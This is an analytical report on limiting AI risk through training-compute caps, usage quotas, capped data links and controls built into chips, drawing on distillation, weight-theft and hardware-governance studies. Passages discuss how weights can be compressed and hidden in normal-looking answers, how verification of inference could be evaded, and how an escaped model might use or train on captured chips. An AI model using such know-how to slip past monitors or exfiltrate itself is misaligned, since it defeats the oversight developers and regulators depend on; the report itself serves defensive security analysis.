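Several rules for AI developers apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic endorsed 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a December disclosure by Kaplan reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that this count includes post-training, and calls the low total bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. A reply to the post notes that the very largest Claude models may still have used more.

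Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar conclusion about regulation. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports him saying that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models and that Anthropic has proposed 10^25 since June. He also wants rules to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. By the formula, the lower threshold gives regulators about 16 more months against leading developers who improve sixfold a year, and 7 to 10 more months against developers who are catching up. Regulators must also be able to find the training run, which is harder if a developer can spread it across many sites connected by slow links.

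A training cap stops protecting against an ability as soon as someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If that lag holds, a downloadable model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear around the middle of 2027. Anyone who downloaded it could skip training and would need only enough chips to run it.

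### Would progress continue on frozen hardware?

The formula assumes that g stays constant, but AI systems are doing a growing share of the research that determines g. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, sixfold a year would become 36-fold, and a 100-fold margin would last 1.3 years instead of 2.6.

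In the extreme case, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion, AI keeps improving its own software at an accelerating rate while the number of chips and human researchers stays the same. Physical limits on chips would still hold, but a 100-fold or even 100,000-fold margin might disappear within months.

Whether this could happen depends partly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. He derives two conditions for an explosion:

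- Each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double efficiency, which here means the research output AI gets from a chip on the tasks it can do. Otherwise each round of improvement supplies less new research than the next round needs.
- Each doubling must also more than double the ceiling that the human-only tasks place on the whole process. AI therefore has to keep taking over those tasks quickly enough.

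Both conditions have to hold. If AI becomes more efficient but doesn't learn to do more tasks, the pace of research is limited by the work people still have to do. AI that learns more tasks without becoming more efficient has to spread the same chips over more work, so the amount of AI labour doesn't increase.

Tadepalli tests the efficiency condition by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff, both on a logarithmic scale. He uses yearly growth factors of about 2.5 for efficiency and 2.4 for staff, which give a ratio of 1.07, barely above the required 1. The capability condition looks easier to meet, with a ratio of 3.45. When he varies the inputs over the range of published evidence, both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 random draws.

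Tadepalli warns against reading this 49% as the probability of an explosion, and his results show how heavily it depends on efficiency growth. None of the draws in the slowest-growing fifth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. His figure of 2.5 blends four estimates that differ widely. Using only the inference estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, about 3.2 times a year on the science test, would raise the ratio from 1.07 to 1.36. Using only the gains that an earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found to be independent of scale, about 9% a year, would lower it to 0.1.

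His model also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute for their experiments. The need for that experimental compute is the main reason to doubt that an explosion is possible.

### The argument that experiments need chips

Researchers usually can't tell in advance whether a new training method will help. They have to test it by training models, which takes chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

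Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out this objection with a standard formula from economics. A parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace another, and the further it is below zero, the harder replacement is. If thinking and compute have equal weight, and compute stays fixed, then even unlimited thinking can speed up progress by a factor of at most

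**2^(−1/ρ)**

Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of roughly 6 times today's speed. The ceiling rises to 32 times today's speed if ρ is −0.2, and there is no ceiling if ρ is zero.

Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. The economic studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of workers to equipment, while applying them to AI means extrapolating over many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

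Davidson also replies that the number of experiments need not stay fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. He notes that experiments close in size to the largest training runs have become fewer over the past decade, since training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This answers the objection that only experiments of that size are informative. His final reply, which he ranks as roughly the most important, is that AI can improve by several routes and only one has to work. Some routes, such as building better tools around an existing model, may need no compute-heavy experiments. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40%.

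The point about the past decade is weaker if progress seemed steady only because training runs were growing. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept rising as developers used more compute, and it would have stayed the same on fixed hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months and compute has little time to grow between measurements.

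Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A 2026 model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP performs as well as 2025 methods would on 10^26, which suggests a 3.3-fold gain. A model trained with the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP performs only as well as the old methods would on 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain that would survive a freeze is 2.5-fold. AI companies could run this comparison on their own models, and he asks them to publish the results, which would settle more than further argument about ρ.

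### Would compute caps slow research?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the original experiments. A cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap on total operations at the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

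These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, but researchers under a cap would probably use less compute. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use the equivalent of around 1,000 H100s.

A count of innovations also gives a minor tweak the same weight as the transformer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article from a team at the University of Chicago, finds that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This seems to conflict with Barnett's entry for the transformer, whose inventors used a single machine with eight chips, older and slower than H100s. But the original experiments could be small because they didn't need to reach the scale of the big training runs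 where the benefit became large. Under a strict compute cap, someone could still have invented the transformer, but most of its later 352-fold advantage would have been out of reach.

The case for capping training runs is therefore stronger than the case for capping research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that restricting algorithmic research while compute keeps growing would probably not work, because old ideas become more valuable with scale.

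### How much room is left

Better algorithms can't raise e forever. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could make training about 10^12 times more efficient than a future GPT-6's. A person learns what an adult knows with roughly 10^24 operations, while Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10^29. Matching human efficiency would therefore gain at least five factors of ten. Forethought adds another four to ten factors of ten for better data than people learn from and better algorithms than the brain's, for a total of 9 to 15, with 12 in the middle.

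The starting point now looks high. If a Claude model trained on less than 10^26 FLOP is a fair stand-in for that GPT-6, the gap to a human lifetime is at most two factors of ten, and the total is 6 to 12 factors of ten. Even so, nine factors of ten would take over 11 years to use up at a sixfold gain each year, so the ceiling does very little to support a safety case today.

Chips can also improve, though this doesn't help chips that are already installed. Forethought expects present technology to increase operations per joule by another factor of about 200, and expects a total increase of over a million times before ordinary computing reaches a thermodynamic limit.

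### Landauer's bound and encryption keys

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits, however much the model improves.

The bound is useful for judging encryption, which a developer might use to protect a model's weights. A 128-bit key is one of 2^128 possible keys, or 3.4 × 10^38. If a computer erases only one bit for each key it tries, trying them all takes

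**3.4 × 10^38 / (3 × 10^20) ≈ 10^18 joules**

This is about 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year, so thermodynamics doesn't rule out the search, but current technology makes it hopeless. If testing one key takes 1,000 operations, the search would use 300 million years of the world's electricity at today's rate of around 10^13 operations per joule.

Thermodynamics alone rules out a brute-force search for a 256-bit key. There are 1.2 × 10^77 possible keys, and erasing one bit for each takes about 4 × 10^56 joules. The Sun will emit roughly 10^44 joules in its lifetime, so the search would need the lifetime output of several trillion Suns. Cooling the computer to 3 degrees above absolute zero would reduce the energy only a hundredfold.

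Reversible computers would escape this bound, because in principle they can compute without erasing information. Nobody has built one at close to the necessary scale, and such a machine would still need time to go through the keys. Quantum computers could use Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among N in about √N steps. A 256-bit key would take about 2^128 steps, mostly one after another. At a billion steps a second, one machine would need about 10^22 years, and a million machines would be only a thousand times faster.

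An attacker could avoid all of this by stealing the key. The computer that uses the weights must hold the key in memory at some point, and an administrator may be able to retrieve it. The energy bound doesn't measure how hard either kind of theft is.

It also applies only to trying every key. Nobody has proved that modern ciphers have no shortcut, and other kinds of encryption have well-known ones. RSA, which protects much internet traffic, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. For an 896-bit number, testing every possible divisor would mean up to 2^448 attempts, which by Landauer's bound would take far more energy than the observable universe contains. But mathematicians have long known methods that need vastly fewer steps.

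On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit public challenge number. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the record had stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 3, when Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, the type of chip used for AI. They got more work from each machine and used idle machines that nobody had counted, so both e and R rose.

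The security of RSA at a given key length has always depended on the assumption that attackers lack the computing power to break it, and Weis now considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of GPUs. Better engineering of this kind could not threaten a sound 256-bit cipher, because trying the possible keys would still take far too much computation, so an attacker would need a mathematical shortcut or a stolen key.

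## Rate limits and capped data links

A thief with the key can read encrypted weights but still has to get them out of the building. Developers can cap how much data leaves and how fast. They can also cap how much each customer uses the model. People call both caps rate limits, although they protect against different things.

A quota caps how much each customer can use. The developer's software counts the requests or tokens that each account uses and refuses further requests once the account reaches its allowance. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a data centre or secure enclave in a given time. A quota is always a software setting, but engineers can either set an egress limit in software or build it into the equipment at the end of the cable.

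### What a quota limits

Companies set quotas mostly for commercial reasons. The researcher Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that a customer who uses a model ten times as heavily costs the company roughly ten times as much, so a flat monthly fee only works if the company limits heavy use. Heim thinks companies currently prefer such limits to higher prices. Companies also change their quotas. In late March 2026, as Anthropic cut its peak-hour quotas, some Claude users reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Someone who stole a password or persuaded a member of staff could also change a quota.

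Even when nobody touches the setting, a quota limits only what one account can do:

**total use ≤ number of accounts × allowance per account**

If each account is limited to a million tokens a day, getting 100 million tokens in a day takes 100 accounts. The quota doesn't limit the number of accounts, so the only hard limit on the total is how much text the developer's chips can generate.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

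The best evidence that this matters comes from distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it says several Chinese AI companies have used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in bulk. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 accounts, to MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). An exchange is one request and its reply. Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges over an entire campaign. One proxy network, which resold access to Claude, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

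The numbers then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives these counts:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not given |
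| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account. A tighter quota might have slowed it down. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the replies for training. A tighter quota would not have affected that operation, because each account made fewer than six requests a day.

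*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the market that supplies the accounts. Sellers register them in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. If a forgery fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass the identity check in person. Some resellers also split the quota of one premium subscription among several customers. Multiplying accounts can also make each token cheaper. Chinese buyers pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because resellers use up free sign-up credits and sell logs of their customers' conversations to companies that want training data.

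Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, but American security agencies make similar ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies that took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They spread their requests over several providers and switched automatically when one blocked them, so no single provider could see the total. The three immediate steps the agencies recommend are detecting suspicious patterns (such as new accounts that go straight to maximum usage), subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and sharing information between companies; they do not include lower quotas.

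Banning accounts has its own difficulties. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and restored 42,000 after appeals. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Newer defences seem to work better. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut to Alibaba's campaign would still leave 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the combined total for all three companies in the February report, and a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Either might be enough to help a competitor, since Anthropic found that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these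 campaigns collected. Distillers also have a strong incentive to look for ways round the new methods.

### The arithmetic of a capped link

An egress limit supports a stronger claim because it caps the total amount of data that leaves. A message of n bits can take only 2^n different forms, so it can't convey more than n bits of information. If 10 GB leaves a building, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 GB of information, however skilled the thief or capable the model helping them.

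The 10 GB limit has to count data leaving by every route, including drives in someone's pocket, radio signals from the equipment and information hidden in the timing of messages. It also applies only to data the thief doesn't already have. If a company built its model by lightly adjusting a public one, a thief could download the public model and steal only the changes.

Suppose the weights of Kimi K2.6, which take up 500 GB (4 × 10^12 bits), were secret. Sending them over a link capped at 1 Mbit/s would take 4 million seconds, or about 46 days. At 10 Mbit/s, it would take 4.6 days.

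The cap can't be set too low, because the link also has to carry the model's answers. At about 4 bytes per token, the Blackwell rack's 400,000 tokens per second amount to 13 Mbit/s of legitimate text. A link with that capacity could carry all the weights out in under four days. A link sized for coding agents, at 120,000 tokens per second, would take 12 days.

This problem is worse for larger companies. Serving the same model on 1,000 racks instead of one requires a thousand times the bandwidth, but the weights are no larger, so someone could copy them out in about five minutes.

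The time a theft would take is

**T = (M × w) / (V × t)**

where M is the size of the weights and V is the amount of legitimate text the company sends per day. The thief can compress the weights to a fraction w of their size. The company can compress its text to a fraction t and then tighten the cap to match. Researchers have recently made large advances on both sides.

### Compressing the weights

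Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model has to be in a form that chips can use quickly. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a thief, who doesn't have this constraint, could shrink the weights if repairing them afterwards could take a lot of work.

They divided the weights into small groups, matched each group to the nearest entry in a shared codebook, and stored only the entry's number. They then compressed the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. This damaged the model, so they repaired it with further training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Random weights given the same further training scored no better than chance, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

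On Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, this reduced each weight to 1.15 bits and lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by only 1.6%. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. They also suggest that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. This estimate is much less certain because it is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals rather than on how well a repaired model performed.

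These ratios assume 16-bit weights, but Kimi K2.6 uses 4-bit weights and takes up 500 GB. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight would reduce it to 144 GB, about 3.5 times smaller, and compressing it to 0.1 bits would reduce it to 12.5 GB, 40 times smaller. Applying the 14-fold or 160-fold figure to a model already compressed to 4 bits would therefore overstate the danger by a factor of four.

Brown and colleagues also estimate the probability that a theft finishes before anyone notices. If the defender has a probability p of catching the theft each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, an attempt to steal 500 GB of weights over a 1 Mbit/s link succeeds 63% of the time. Compressing the weights to 144 GB shortens the theft to 13 days and raises the chance of success to 87%. A cap that stretches a theft over weeks therefore helps little unless someone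 is likely to detect the theft in that time.

They tested several ways to protect the weights themselves and found a hidden watermark the most promising. It adds little overhead and helps the owner show where a stolen copy came from, but it doesn't slow the theft.

### Compressing the answers

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) studies how few bits a company needs to send a model's answers. Gzip, a common compression program, reduces most text to about a third of its size. A language model can reduce it to about a tenth by predicting each token before encoding it. A token takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/1,024. The recipient needs an identical copy of the model to decode the message, so a small public model has to run outside the secure enclave.

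Adapters, which are small add-ons trained on one kind of text, halve the size again to roughly 0.05. All of these methods reproduce the answer exactly. If the company is willing to change the wording, it can have the model shorten the answer before compressing it, which gives about 0.03.

The table shows how this affects a link that serves one rack at 400,000 tokens per second. In each row, the cap is just high enough to let the compressed text through.

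| Treatment of the text | Cap needed | Time to steal 500 GB (4 bits per weight) | Time to steal 144 GB (1.15 bits) | Time to steal 12.5 GB (0.1 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 Mbit/s | 3.6 days | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Gzip (0.33) | 4.2 Mbit/s | 11 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Language model (0.1) | 1.3 Mbit/s | 36 days | 10 days | 22 hours |
| With adapters (0.05) | 0.64 Mbit/s | 72 days | 21 days | 1.8 days |
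| Shorter rewriting (0.03) | 0.38 Mbit/s | 121 days | 35 days | 3 days |

The best text compression more than offsets the weight compression that Brown and colleagues measured, but not the 0.1 bits they think possible. None of these times is long for one rack, and they would be a thousand times shorter for a company with 1,000 racks.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much more extreme form of compression. A small model at the receiving end of the link answers the question, then generates ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. The large model can reproduce those questions by simulating the small one, so it sends only the ten answers, at one bit each. The small model then revises its attempt. This method uses 0.06% to 0.4% of the bits in a full answer, and it fixed 7% to 72% of the small model's errors on problems the large model could solve.

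But the small model did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so most of that improvement didn't come from the large model. On competition geometry problems, it fixed 28% alone and 37% with the ten bits, the largest difference on any of the eight tests. On two tests it did better alone. A company setting a cap shouldn't assume that ten bits of help can replace the large model's full answer.

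### Checking the text for hidden data

A thief who filled the link with model weights would leave no room for customers' answers, and someone would soon notice. So a careful thief would hide the weights in normal-looking answers, for example through small choices of wording, and collect those answers from accounts they control.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect stolen data hidden in a model's answers. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to choose one. If the server must generate its random numbers from a known starting value, a second, trusted computer can repeat the calculation and check each token. Small rounding differences between machines sometimes change the choice without any tampering, so a thief can hide data only in choices close enough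 for rounding to change. The second computer can read a finished answer all at once, as in prefill, so checking an answer takes much less computation than writing it.

On an open model with 30 billion weights, this left a thief able to use less than 0.5% of the traffic, which makes a theft more than 200 times slower. The rack's 3.6 days would become about two years, and the 144 GB version would take about seven months. Lossless compression of the text would add little protection, because data hidden in the choice of tokens survives compression.

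This gains much more than compression does, but it depends on thieves not getting into the second computer rather than on a physical limit. It also misses a model that writes out its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted copy would write the same thing.

### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, first draft, March 2026) contains the most detailed plan for a physical egress limit. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest level in a scheme that the RAND Corporation published in 2024. It means protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking institutions. The draft describes these operations as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with budgets of up to $1 billion.

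Under the draft, a company keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. There, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Hardware caps how fast data can leave an enclave, and the cap holds even if an undetected intruder takes over the software inside. Anything too large for the link has to travel on encrypted drives. The cap could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as a major open question.

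The draft states that this approach assumes the model is substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where that isn't true, the company needs other controls. To reduce the amount of data sent out, the draft suggests that a company put programs that need a lot of data inside the enclave, remove the model's reasoning from its answers, or combine many results into one. The company can also let the protected model send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside carry out.

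The assumption is more realistic for the company the draft describes, which mainly uses its best model for its own AI research, than for one that serves the public. Even for that company, the cap would be tight. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the caps, but suppose a company wants the theft of a trillion-weight model to take a year. If thieves can compress the weights to 144 GB, the cap has to be about 36 kbit/s for the whole enclave, however many racks it contains. That allows about 1,100 tokens per second of plain text, or 23,000 with the best lossless compression, which is 6% of what one rack can generate. If thieves can compress the weights to 0.1 bits each, the cap falls to about 3 kbit/s, which allows only 2,000 compressed tokens per second.

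A year may also be longer than necessary. Open models are only six or seven months behind at hacking, so stolen weights lose much of their value in less than a year.

### What still fits through the link

An egress limit protects large secrets but does little to stop most harmful messages, which are small. A 750-word letter is about 4 KB and crosses a 1 Mbit/s link in about 0.03 seconds and a 3 kbit/s link in about ten seconds. A letter of that length could hold instructions to an accomplice or describe a new training method that the company wanted to keep secret.

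The limit also does little to prevent hacking if the link leads to the internet. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy cost about as much as 2.8 million tokens, or 11 MB of text. A 1 Mbit/s link would take 46 days to send 500 GB of weights, and in that time it could carry the full text of more than 44,000 such attacks. Most of that text would be reasoning, which doesn't need to cross the link.

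A capped link can also carry enough answers to distill a model, unless the cap is very tight. If an average answer has 1,000 tokens, Zhipu's 3.4 million exchanges come to about 14 GB, which takes 30 hours at 1 Mbit/s. Alibaba's 151 million come to about 600 GB, slightly more than the weights, and would take 56 days. Compression would shorten both times considerably. Authorized users could collect the answers without breaking into anything, so the company would also have to control who receives answers and what they keep.

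Encryption keys are smaller still. A company that follows the SL5 draft moves its largest files on encrypted drives, and someone who steals one of those drives needs only the key to read it. Sending a 256-bit key takes less than a tenth of a second, even at 3 kbit/s.

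## Controls built into AI chips

An egress cap protects only the building where it is installed. It doesn't affect chips smuggled abroad or limit what a model does with the chips it already runs on. Engineers could instead build limits into the chips, so that the limits apply wherever the chips are. Such limits are one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a feature of a chip or its firmware (the built-in software that starts and manages the chip) that reports, verifies or restricts how people use the chip.

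Most proposals for controls built into AI chips come from people who want to stop smuggling or verify treaties, so the controls are meant to constrain the chips' owners. Only some would also restrict a model running on the chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. The four ratings are deployable now, near-term (needs engineering work but no new research), in need of research (plausible, but with no working prototype) and speculative. The monitoring methods that Ansari rates deployable now all work from outside the chip. For example, cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and data centres meter their electricity. Software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Controls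 inside the chip could be harder to fool, but most are much further from use.

### Timing a signal to find a chip

A location check uses the speed of light. The chip holds a secret key. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and replies, and the server times the round trip. Then

**distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2**

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and receives a correctly signed reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is within 500 km, or within 750 km if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. China's southern coast is roughly 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be there.

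Busy networks add delay, which can make a nearby chip look distant. A distant chip can't be made to look near as long as its key stays inside it, because no signal travels faster than light. The check sets a maximum distance to the key, so if someone managed to copy the key out of the chip, the check would locate the copy.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the American bill on chip tracking, puts the accuracy of location tracking at about 50 miles and reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. The method needs only a software update. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either level of accuracy is enough to show whether a chip is in Singapore or China, but not which building in a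 city it is in.

A location check on AI chips limits only the chips' owners. A regulator can use it to find out where computing power is, but it doesn't reduce that power. A model in an approved data centre can still use every chip there at full speed, and so can a customer who logs in from another country.

### Licences that run out

A licensed chip works only until it uses up its allowance, which could be a number of hours or operations. Before that happens, the owner asks the issuer (a government office or the manufacturer) for more. The issuer decides whether the owner is still entitled to the chip and, if so, signs a new licence for that chip alone. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored permanently inside it. If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops when the allowance runs out. In 2024, researchers at RAND described a version they called offline licensing, because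 someone can carry the licence to the chip on a drive.

One design, which Ansari credits to Petrie, spreads the check over about 10,000 small security blocks, each able to switch off a part that the chip needs to work. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to get past many blocks, but no single protective shell covers them all.

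A licence limits whatever runs on the chip, including a model. If the 100 chips in the earlier example had a licence for 72,000 chip-hours, a model that had taken control of them could use at most that amount, provided the issuer noticed the problem before renewing the licence. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the simulated network took 15.4 hours, so a monthly licence would expire far too late to stop such an attack. Daily licences would cut the model off sooner, but if the issuer's own system failed for a day, every licensed chip would stop.

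The scheme also depends on the issuer's signing key. Anyone who stole it could license any chip for as long as they liked.

### Counting operations

Regulators who set a training threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, currently rely on developers to report their own compute totals. A meter on the chip could provide those totals instead. H100s already have counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest option. It is also the weakest against a determined opponent, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

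A second difficulty is adding up the counts from different chips. At 40% of its stated speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10,000 of them reach 10^25 in 29 days. Each chip records only its own 10^21 operations, and that count is the same whether the 10,000 chips worked on one large training run or on thousands of unrelated jobs. To get the total for a training run, someone has to establish which chips worked on it together.

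A counter on a chip limits the owner or the model only when the designer adds a rule that stops the chip at a set number. The counter then works much like a licence.

### A guarantee processor

FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, would place an AI chip and a much smaller guarantee processor together in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor would check every instruction and all data entering or leaving the AI chip against a set of rules, and block anything that breaks them. The design is flexible because the rules are software, so the parties to an agreement could change them without replacing the chips.

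Petrie and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari summarises, recommend basing the guarantee processor on open-source designs, which outsiders can inspect. One enclosure is easier to harden than 10,000 exposed blocks, but an attacker who breaches it bypasses all the protection. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor.

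This is the most ambitious of the proposals, and it could limit the model itself. A model that escaped onto someone else's FlexHEG chips would face the same rules. But the rules can only cover things that the processor can recognise. A chip can easily check a rule to stop after 10^25 operations, but not a rule against helping anyone break into a network, because it does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is writing an attack or a letter.

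Ansari rates secure on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, as needing research, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop it and that the chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. If work had started when Ansari wrote, in April 2026, the chips would reach that point between late 2031 and early 2034, and older chips without the mechanism would still work. The delay also matters because these schemes are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

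Ansari also argues that designers should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. A broken seal is useful to a treaty inspector, whose job is to detect tampering, but much less useful in a safety case about a rogue model, because the harm may be done before anyone checks the seal.

### Slow links between groups of chips

The same RAND researchers proposed a "fixed set", in which the hardware lets a small group of chips exchange data at full speed but allows only a slow link to anything outside the group. The aim is to let people run models while preventing them from combining thousands of chips to train a large one.

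Training needs much more communication between chips than inference does. Usually, each group of chips trains on different text, and all the groups combine their changes to the weights after every step. For a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight, that means moving about 2 TB per step. This would take 4.4 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, so the transfers for a 10,000-step run would take about five years.

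Seven H100s can hold a trillion-weight model, so a group of eight can run it without using chips outside the group. The cap therefore restricts training, whether by owners or by a model training its successor, but hardly affects a finished model running many copies of itself.

### Slowing a chip while it runs

All these mechanisms either leave the chip at full speed or stop it from doing something entirely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton study by Ma and Forzani (July 2026), proposes circuits that slow the chip by degrees. A trusted authority, or a detector on the chip, would signal the circuits when a model's behaviour looked suspicious. People could then investigate while the model ran at a fraction of its normal speed.

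The study simulated an A100 and compared ways of restricting its memory system. The four it selected act on two memories on the chip: the L2 cache, which all the arithmetic units share, and the small "shared memory" inside each core. The table shows how much speed the chip loses when the resource falls to one-eighth of normal or, for latency, when the delay rises to eight times normal. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

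| Control | How it works | Slowdown reading a prompt (prefill) | Slowdown writing an answer (decode) | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | New data can use only part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 latency | Each request waits before the cache handles it | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 bandwidth | The cache replies less often | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared memory ports | Each core can read fewer places at once | 63% | 17% | None |

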